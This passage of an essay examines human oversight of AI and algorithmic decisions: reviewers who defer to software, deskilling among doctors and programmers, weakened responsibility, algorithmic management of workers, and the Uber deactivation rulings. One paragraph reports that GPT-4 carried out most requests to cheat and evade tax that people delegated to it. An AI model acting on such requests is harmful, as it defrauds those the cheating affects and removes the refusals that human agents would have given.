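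A reviewer who obeys a traffic light may simply be deferring to a second machine. The trial also used errors that people had inserted, which other models could be expected to notice. The study of AI judges that Hill cites suggests that models often share the mistakes they make on their own, and when all the models are wrong in the same way, the light will be green. The light is still useful if it directs the doctor's limited attention to doubtful cases and the doctor has some other way to check them.

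### Can a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues that governments have relied far too readily on human reviewers, who are mostly unable to perform the oversight that official policies expect of them. Because a reviewer nevertheless looks like a safeguard, agencies can adopt algorithms without having to defend them, and can escape accountability when those algorithms do harm. Requiring oversight may then leave people worse off than having no such rule, since without the reviewer someone might have asked whether the agency should use the system at all.

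The doctor trials support Green's first point. Even trained professionals, with more than ten minutes per case and no penalty for disagreeing, failed to catch serious mistakes. An office that gives its staff less time and training has no reason to expect better results.

But the claim that oversight does not protect people is too general. The Dane County judge spared many defendants unnecessary cash bail that the tool would have imposed. Colorado's social workers protected children better with a score than without it, and probably better than the score could have done alone. In both places the reviewers had information that the software lacked, and the designers of Colorado's tool built it with this in mind. Green's second flaw depends on the first, so it is a much weaker objection where an agency can show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

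Green's proposal allows for such cases. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval before adopting it. The Colorado trial provides the kind of evidence he has in mind. It took 17 months and required statewide hospital records, which few agencies could manage for every tool, but a smaller test with planted errors would take a few days. An agency unwilling to run even the smaller test has little basis for telling the public that a person checks every decision.

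Reviewers cannot correct some faults, even when their office treats them well, because they handle one case at a time. A nurse checking the healthcare algorithm's scores might have moved a very ill patient up the list, but she could hardly have seen from single files that the model consistently underrated Black patients because it predicted costs. A caseworker who finds a fraud threshold too strict can pay the honest claimant in front of her, but she cannot change the threshold for claimants whose files go to someone else.

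## Does relying on AI weaken people's skill and sense of responsibility?

The people in those trials reviewed AI output with skills they already had, and most did so for only an hour or two. Years of working with AI could change the reviewers themselves. Skills can fade without practice, and a beginner who always has help may never acquire them. People may also stop feeling that a decision is theirs if a machine proposed it.

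### Experienced doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happened when doctors who had got used to this help worked without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

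The 19 doctors, at four Polish centres, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 procedures they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

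This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the season, other trends or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the other patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of procedures in the three periods. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, this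 group's rate after using AI was about the same as before.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For Norway's experienced doctors, the figure for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A fall of 15 or 20 per cent in the odds would be compatible with both results. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so the Polish doctors may have kept the habit of waiting for AI to flag something.

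A real loss of skill could be worth accepting if the AI is available often enough. Suppose a doctor's detection rate rises by 4 percentage points when the AI is on and falls by 6 points when it is off. The doctor will find more overall only if the AI is on for more than 60 per cent of procedures. A hospital with one AI system for three examination rooms would be worse off, because the AI would cover only about a third of procedures.

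### Learning a skill with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers had to learn Trio, a software library none of them had used. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, including complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill of finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

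How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 per cent. Another four, who kept asking it to check and repair their code, took 31 minutes and scored only 24 per cent. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who scored better may have been more curious to begin with.

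The experiment tested knowledge straight after a short task, so it can't show what happens over a career. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents that do the work without needing detailed questions. Their pilot studies also suggest it would be hard to make people practise unaided. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning.

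Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable harm to exam scores. In three further trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 people in total, AI help also made people do worse when they later worked without it, mostly those who had asked for solutions.

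Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall result. In their trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised later test scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, also found that doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI did better in their later independent work, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

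AI may sometimes need to give learners direct help rather than make them struggle. Fan also describes a semester-long trial in which students who received only prompts to reflect on their work often did not act on them. Direct feedback roughly tripled the odds that students would revise their work.

### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Tools change which skills people need, and few of us regret losing the ability to do long division quickly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. They give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS.

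The example works for a motorist but less well for a ship's officer when someone has jammed the satellite signal, because the officer has to notice that the position on the screen is wrong and find the real one. Whether a lost skill matters depends on who has to step in when the tool fails and what they need to know to do it.

Shen and Tamkin left questions on writing code out of their quiz, since a programmer can look up forgotten syntax. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because a person needs these to judge an AI's code. The largest loss was therefore in a skill that supervision requires. The same is true of colonoscopy, where a doctor must be able to spot growths unaided to catch one the AI missed. In a benefits office, caseworkers can safely forget how to calculate a payment by hand if someone else checks the formula, but they still need to know how to recognise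 a family in trouble from an odd-looking file.

As AI gets better at checking AI, debugging by hand may become as unnecessary as remembering syntax, at least for many kinds of error. But a supervisor would still have to know what the program is for and recognise when it does something else, and it is not clear how people would learn this without having worked closely on programs themselves.

An organisation could easily miss a loss of skill among its staff. Fan points out that records of AI use come mostly from people who are already skilled, and show what they produce with AI, not what they could do without it. An office's output might rise for years, and managers might discover the loss only when experienced staff retire. Nobody yet knows whether this is happening on a large scale, because the large datasets from general-purpose assistants don't measure learning and the trials that do are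 small.

### Feeling like the author of a decision

A skilled reviewer also has to care about the result. The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished legal or moral liability for harm from a sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* applies this distinction to self-driving cars. People who trusted the car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible, but how much they felt in control did not significantly affect whether they intended to intervene when something went wrong.

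The sense of agency is the feeling of having made something happen. Psychologists can measure it without asking people how they feel, because people who deliberately cause an event tend to underestimate the time between their action and the event. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* reported that this effect weakened gradually as automation increased.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used the same measure in a simple game. A player pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. The 47 players in the analysis judged the gap between the key press and the computer's voice to be about 42 milliseconds too short, a sign that they felt they had caused the voice. They showed no such effect for the character's movement. Yet when asked directly, players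 said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and mostly, and reasonably, denied it if they had pressed the space bar and got a random one.

Didion and colleagues conclude that designers should get people to reflect on their responsibility rather than assume they will feel it. The experiment used a trivial game and no AI, so it is only weak evidence about caseworkers' daily work. A small email experiment supports the idea that specific instructions matter. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less in control when they wrote replies by answering an AI's questions than when they gave the AI their own instructions or wrote unaided.

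People's sense of agency and the responsibility they report can move in opposite directions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They said they were less responsible when they worked with an AI, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases.

People's sense of responsibility may depend more on how many real options they have than on whether AI is involved. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. In the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but those with two felt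 about as responsible as those with six.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants software to rule out dangerous choices. But accuracy improved only when the AI left a single option, so the design that prevented most crashes also weakened people's sense of responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn against adding a second, useless option to make people feel responsible. A reviewer who felt responsible but couldn't change the result would be in a moral crumple zone and might not even object.

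### Cheating through a machine

People may also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten rolls of a die that only they could see, and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to do it.

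| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The rates were similar in a second study of 801 people, where those offered a machine could choose whether to use it and about half did. Someone turning a dial towards profit doesn't have to state that a two should become a six, as someone writing a rule does.

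The researchers also asked about moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so a weaker sense of responsibility probably explains the cheating, but this is not established. People may also take a dial that offers profit as a goal to mean that seeking profit is allowed. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people sharing money with someone else gave less if they involved an AI, and those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. People who were generous in general used the AI more, so the smaller gifts don't seem to be due to selfish people choosing it.

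Delegating to a person can have a similar effect. When Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for a human and for a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents carried out 42 per cent of requests to cheat fully, while GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In a similar game about evading tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. These models are old, and a specific ban on cheating made them comply much less often. Still, an organisation that replaces staff with software may lose people who would have refused or complained, such as Colleen Taylor, who objected to Robodebt.

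A manager who wants to pay out less can likewise give a model a savings target without writing down that honest claimants will lose money. The vague goal makes it easier for the manager to avoid thinking about them, and harder for anyone else to prove what the manager intended.

### Handing over moral judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of ethical ability through lack of practice "moral deskilling". In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she argues that people develop good moral judgement by repeatedly facing real situations, so letting machines handle those situations could weaken it. She thinks technology could also strengthen moral skill, depending on how people design and use it.

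To measure how often people hand over this kind of judgement to an AI assistant, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would leave moral judgements to it, and that the user would leave personal decisions or actions to it.

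Severe risks were rare. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked what to say to a partner and appeared to send the assistant's messages word for word. A few later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

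These figures mostly measure risk, not harm. The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, though many people who regret a message would never tell the assistant. The ratings are also approximate. The model came within one level of a human rater more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale two raters choosing at random would do so 62.5 per cent of the time. Because the researchers looked at single conversations, they could not tell whether anyone's judgement got worse over months. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe risks, so a company that trains its assistant to please people could encourage them to hand over more of their judgement.

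AI can also help people practise a moral skill. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan reviews, participants practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. They wrote their own messages, unlike the users who sent the assistant's messages to their partners. A benefits office could do the same with refusal letters, with caseworkers writing the reasons and software criticising what they wrote.

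## What does management by software do to the dignity of workers?

Caseworkers who use software to judge claims may also be managed by software. In what researchers call algorithmic management, employers use software to set shifts, time tasks, rate conversations and pick out staff to discipline or dismiss. Like claimants, these workers face the consequences of a score that somebody else has to explain.

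### What dignity at work consists of

An employer who respects workers' dignity gives them reasons for decisions about them and listens to their reasons in return. The employer also gives them some control over how they do the job, and doesn't watch their every movement or treat them as disposable.

*The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work* (Bankins and Formosa, 2023) brings together several philosophical defences of these demands. On a Kantian view, people are rational agents with authority over their own lives, so a job should let them use and develop their reason. Martha Nussbaum starts from what people need to flourish. One of her central human capabilities is "being able to work as a human being", which includes practical reasoning, some control over one's surroundings and mutual recognition among colleagues.

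Each view explains some wrongs better than the other. A Kantian would object to a firm that sacks someone without a hearing, even if that person finds a better job the next day. Nussbaum's view better explains what is wrong with a secure, well-paid job that gives a person nothing to think about and nobody to talk to.

Neither view rules out targets, awkward shifts or dismissals. Bankins and Formosa accept that efficiency can sometimes outweigh the meaning people find in their work, and that some workers would happily take a duller job for more money or free time. It is harder to compensate workers fairly for losing the chance to answer an accusation, because a worker who cannot answer may lose the money too.

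### From a recording to a dismissal

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 managerial tasks that software can take on. Some involve collecting data, such as how fast people work, where they are, how alert they seem and what they say on the phone. Others involve using the data to set targets, keep a leaderboard, reward good work or sanction poor work.

Suppose an agent in a call centre takes a call from a customer who is already furious about a bill. The employer records the call, and sentiment-analysis software, which estimates a conversation's emotional tone, gives it a low score. Another program averages that score with those of the month's other calls and compares the average with a target. If it falls short, the agent may lose a bonus or a popular shift, then get a warning, and eventually lose the job.

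A supervisor listening in would have heard why the call went badly, or could have asked the agent. The software's score leaves out the reason, and individual calls can't be seen in the monthly average. When the agent finally meets a manager, the manager complains that the average was 61 and should have been 65. The agent has no particular call to explain, and the manager may not know how to find one.

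In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) call this loss of context "decontextualization". They argue that it is a neglected part of how online pieceworkers decide whether to comply with surveillance, adapt to it or resist it.

A loss of good shifts can be harder to dispute than a warning, because the worker may not realise there is anything to challenge. They may put it down to a quiet month and never learn that a score caused it.

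*Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, asks companies to keep a public register of the algorithms they use to manage people. For each algorithm, the register would list the data it uses, where the data comes from, how much each item counts and whether the output is advice or a decision. It would also describe the training and authority of the people who review decisions, which matters because a worker who understands a score still needs someone with the power to change it.

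### How common it is

In a survey published in 2025, the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software their firms used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

| Firms using software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
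|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes tools that only collect data about workers, and many of the tools do not use AI, so a firm with an electronic timesheet could count. The more worrying uses are less common. Across all six countries, 14 per cent of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23 per cent to reward good performance. American firms are unusually likely to use these tools, and they also use them in more ways. More than three-quarters of American managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses.

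A European Union survey from October 2026 gives a lower figure. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that 42 per cent of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36 per cent named performance monitoring among their current uses. The two surveys covered different firms and asked different questions, so the gap doesn't mean that use has fallen. Aloisi and De Stefano also cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, which associates algorithmic monitoring of performance with more strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association could arise partly because firms with stressful jobs are more inclined to monitor workers.

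In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers said that the tools improved their decisions, which they credited partly to having more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds of those using the tools had at least one concern. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Another 27 per cent said that they couldn't follow the software's logic, which means they can't give a worker reasons for a score.

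### Scored calls in Britain

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis.

Employers argued, reasonably, that software can analyse every call and show where people need training, whereas supervisors used to judge an agent by listening to a small sample. But some agents saw their scores drop after the software was introduced and couldn't find out why. Union representatives said that sentiment scores could affect variable pay by up to 40 per cent. That would be up to £120 for an agent with a £300 monthly bonus.

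Developers and managers usually told representatives that the software analysed only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that it marked people down for their accent or for being neurodivergent. The study did not test the software, so they could be wrong. But representatives who cannot see the criteria cannot check, and many managers seemed to understand the scoring little better than their staff did.

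Pannini and Benassi found that workers were less negative where they could more easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. In some call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others this was difficult to arrange. The power to correct mistakes was also key to whether employees thought the system was fair.

This fits the idea that dignity depends on being able to answer, but it doesn't prove that the right to challenge scores improved workers' attitudes. Employers who allow challenges may also pay better or listen more. Workers can also feel better about an appeals process that rarely changes anything. It would help to know how many scores managers reviewed and how many they changed.

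### What experiments on managed workers find

Experiments can separate the effect of the software from the effect of a bad employer. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four such experiments. It gives differences as Cohen's d, which is closely related to the Hedges' g used for the review experiments.

In the first study, 107 people recalled a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under AI (d = −0.32) and a stronger wish to resist (d = 0.31). The occasions people remember differ in more than who was watching, so the next two experiments put people under surveillance directly.

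In one experiment, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park, believing that either a research assistant or an AI was watching them. After three minutes the watcher complained that they weren't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park. Those with the AI watcher came up with 6.1 ideas on average, and those with the human watcher came up with 8.4 (d = −0.52). Afterwards, about 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 per cent of the other group.

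In the earlier experiment, the human assistant left the students' video room and returned to give the message aloud, while the AI stayed throughout and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, and this time both the assistant and the AI stayed throughout and sent written messages. The AI group still had fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7, d = −0.43) and rated their autonomy lower (3.9 out of 7 against 4.6, d = −0.70). The feeling of lost autonomy statistically accounted for the AI group's extra criticism but not for their smaller number of ideas.

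The "AI Technology Feed" on these calls was an account the researchers had created for the study. The students were reacting to their beliefs about what was watching them, and a more accurate scoring model would not by itself change that.

Changing the purpose of monitoring might affect how much autonomy workers feel they have. In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. Some read that the purpose was to evaluate them, others that it was to give them feedback for their development. They then rated their autonomy out of 7.

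| Purpose | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| To help the worker improve | 3.18 | 3.03 |

People felt less free under an algorithm than under a person only when they were being evaluated (d = −0.30). They felt freer with an algorithm that gave them feedback than with a person who evaluated them. The averages in all four conditions were below the middle of the scale, so participants generally did not feel very free under any kind of observation. They were also only imagining a job, and a real employer who promised feedback but later used the scores to set bonuses would probably lose the benefit quickly.

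Algorithmic management can also change how workers treat one another. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 3,153 people. Management by algorithm made people less willing to help others, apparently because it led them to see others more as objects.

Researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, with either an algorithm or a person guiding and evaluating them. The researchers then asked the workers for advice that might help others do the task. Workers managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20 per cent less advice, and it was of lower quality, according to the researchers' own summary, TUM's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024). Their slogans were about as good as those of workers managed by a person, so a company that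 measured only slogans would have missed the difference in advice.

In another of the team's studies, people were less inclined to help when a manager used an algorithm to evaluate performance, but not when the manager used one to plan work and schedules. The effect remained even when a human manager was involved in the evaluation, which is a problem for employers who hope that keeping a manager in charge will be enough. Regular contact with colleagues seemed to protect people, at least in a survey of transport and logistics workers.

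Two other sets of experiments help show when such effects occur. In *AI-induced indifference*, which had 2,425 participants, people who received an unfair share from an AI were later less generous to other people than those who received one from a person. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 volunteers wrote fundraising messages for an anti-hunger charity. AI evaluation reduced effort by 11 to 14 per cent among volunteers who cared less about the cause, but did not affect effort among those strongly committed to it.

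There is fairly good evidence that algorithmic evaluation makes people feel less free and less inclined to help, while its effect on output varies with the task and the person. But most of the experiments lasted minutes, and over months people might get used to an algorithmic manager or come to resent it more.

### Uber's risk team

An employer can answer many of these worries by saying that a person makes the important decisions. Uber drivers tested that answer in court in Amsterdam.

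Uber deactivated the drivers' accounts, telling them they had committed fraud, and they lost a significant part of their income. Nobody spoke to them first, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. The drivers argued that software had made the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that have serious effects and are made without meaningful human involvement. It also entitles people to information about how such decisions are made.

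Uber replied that its software only raised a suspicion, which a specialist team then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to the law firm De Clercq. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention because the drivers had not contested Uber's explanation, EU Law Analysis (2021) notes.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding in April 2023. It held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the barrister Turner (2023). Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. But the court had no example of the team contacting a driver after the first warning and temporary block, then using that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

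Uber's procedure required two people to agree, which in theory made it better than most, but two reviewers with the same file can easily make the same mistake. A strange detour may look like fraud on a map when the driver was avoiding a closed road, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the driver.

The court also decided related cases, including one against Uber's rival Ola that concerned scores and work allocation rather than dismissal. According to WageIndicator, the drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola distributed rides. Ola and Uber both argued that answering would expose trade secrets. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything, and required the companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and their general weight, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. In October 2023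 a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply, according to Eurofound (2023).

One weakness in the ruling, Metikoš points out, is that the right to an explanation applied only to fully automated decisions. If a manager briefly but genuinely considers a score before dismissing a worker, that worker could therefore have less right to learn how the software reached the score than a worker whom the software dismissed outright. This gives companies a reason to add just enough human review to avoid explaining their decisions.

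The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations, mostly temporary ones. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, says Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human involvement. The authority found that some drivers with low ratings permanently lost their accounts this way. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

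In another dispute, over pay, a foundation acting for drivers has brought a collective action against Uber, alleging that software unlawfully decides who gets each ride and what it pays. The summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites a preliminary estimate that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. The foundation commissioned the estimate, which also implies that slightly more than half of the drivers did not lose out. Even so, a driver whose earnings fall can hardly contest a price that the app recalculates for every trip.

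### Why the effects differ between jobs

Whether AI takes dignity out of a job or adds to it depends largely on what employers have it do. Bankins and Formosa distinguish three paths: AI can replace some of a worker's tasks, create new work "tending the machine", or amplify a worker's skills. They ask how each path affects five things that make work meaningful: completing a whole task, using varied skills, seeing how the work helps others, having autonomy, and belonging to a group.

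Replacement may improve a job if the software takes over the tedious parts. For example, a caseworker who no longer has to retype addresses might spend longer with claimants. The same amount of automation makes the job worse if the software takes over the interviews and the caseworker is left to correct its mistakes, because the caseworker then sees only fragments of each case and seldom meets anyone the work has helped.

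Overseeing an AI system can be skilled work, such as investigating why a model misjudges one group of claimants. It can also mean approving one output after another. Aloisi and De Stefano warn that employers may raise targets because AI supposedly saves time, even though workers now spend much of that time checking and correcting its output.

The Colorado child-protection teams are a good example of amplification. The score summed up a family's history, while the social workers still did the whole task, worked with their colleagues, and used more of their skill on the difficult cases.

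The same system can help some people and restrict others. Call-scoring software may amplify the work of a manager, who can now compare every agent on every call, but it gives the agents no new skill and less freedom in how they talk to customers. The OECD surveyed managers, so the greater autonomy it found was the managers' own. The effects on gig workers are also mixed. The research review in *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* describes software that assigns tasks but leaves food couriers free to plan their routes, and software whose targets force couriers to keep speeding up.

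### Consulting workers first

Workers usually know which of these paths a new system will take them down, but employers often ask them too late. In many of the British call centres, management began consulting staff only after deciding to adopt the software. By then, staff had little influence over how it would affect their pay or disciplinary procedures.

Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested what happens when workers have a say in the design of algorithmic management. Her experiment for the OECD, with workers at three German manufacturing firms, used a simulated system whose features researchers could change in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works councils, which represent employees in German firms, then discussed which version they wanted.

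They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and give workers better jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano cite this as a finding that consultation preserved the gains while improving job quality. This slightly overstates the result, because the improvement was partly the participants' judgement about a simulation. Milanez herself calls for tests with more participants, industries and countries. German works councils also have legal powers and long experience of negotiating over technology, so a firm without one might find agreement harder.

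The experiment is still useful evidence against the assumption that respecting workers' dignity must reduce output. It concerned conventional employment, which the EU's Platform Work Directive does not cover, though a planned Quality Jobs Act may cover it.

### Is software fairer than an arbitrary boss?

Managers played favourites and held grudges long before they had software. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) lists greater consistency and objectivity among the possible benefits of algorithmic management. A worker who has lost shifts because the boss disliked them might prefer to have shifts assigned by a formula.

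Research on performance reviews gives this reply some support. Rilke and Sliwka's *When Algorithms Rate Performance* notes that human ratings cluster near the middle of the scale and are often too generous. They tested whether language models do better. According to IZA@LISER Network's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), the models copied human leniency when the review was subjective but clearly outperformed people when the models had objective data. Schlund and Zitek add that people tend to overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions, and how well others understand them. Some of the preference for a human boss may therefore rest on a mistaken belief in this mutual understanding.

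Consistent scoring reduces one kind of error but can make another worse. Suppose a call-centre agent's calls deserve 72 points on average, the agent needs an average of 70 for a monthly bonus, and scores for single calls typically vary by 20 points either way. If a supervisor listens to four calls a month, the average is typically off by 20/√4, or 10 points, and the agent earns the bonus in only about 58 per cent of months. If software scores 400 calls a month, the average is typically off by 20/√400, or 1 point, which is much fairer to this agent, who then earns the bonus in about 98 per cent of months.

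Suppose the software takes 5 points off every call because of a colleague's accent. The colleague is just as good, but their average settles around 67 and they almost never get the bonus. Scoring more calls does not help, because averaging cancels out random errors but not a deduction made on every call. A fair-minded supervisor with a poor sample would have paid the colleague the bonus more often. The reply therefore holds only if someone has checked the software for errors that repeatedly affect the same people. Managers disagree about how likely such errors are. Those in the United States commonly told the OECD that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no change or an increase.

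Even an unbiased formula may fail to respect workers' dignity. A rule that deducts points for every late arrival treats everyone alike, including the worker whose child was in hospital that morning. A good manager would hear the explanation and make an exception, but managers can also abuse this discretion by excusing only their friends. Software that allows no exceptions protects workers from favouritism but leaves no room for mercy. An employer can make some room for it by letting workers appeal to someone who must give reasons and whose exceptions others can inspect.

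Detailed records could also help workers in a dispute with an unfair manager. If a manager accused a call-centre agent of being rude to a customer, the agent could play back the call. But the agent would need access to the recording, and Uber's drivers had to go to court to see the data behind their dismissals.

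## Should a person decide even where AI decides more accurately?

Most objections to AI decisions concern systems that make mistakes, hide their reasons or treat some groups worse than others. Engineers might one day fix all these faults. Suppose a system decides disability claims more accurately than officials do, is equally accurate for every group, and gives explanations that claimants can follow. If it is still wrong to let that system decide, the reason must be something other than these faults.

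### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka argues that letting AI make a grave decision can be wrong even when it decides more accurately than a person. She starts from the idea that doctors have duties to their own patients, and judges to the defendants in their courtrooms, that go beyond what everyone owes to everyone else. Part of what they owe is recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply because they are persons.

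When a decision could cost someone their liberty or a life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of it by endorsing it for this particular patient or defendant, knowing what it will mean for their life. She argues that an AI system can't do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. If the system decides, or a judge merely reports its output, the defendant doesn't get the respect the judge owed them, even if every expert agrees that the sentence is correct.

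Nothing went wrong with the outcome, and everyone knows which judge should have taken on the decision, so this is not a responsibility gap.

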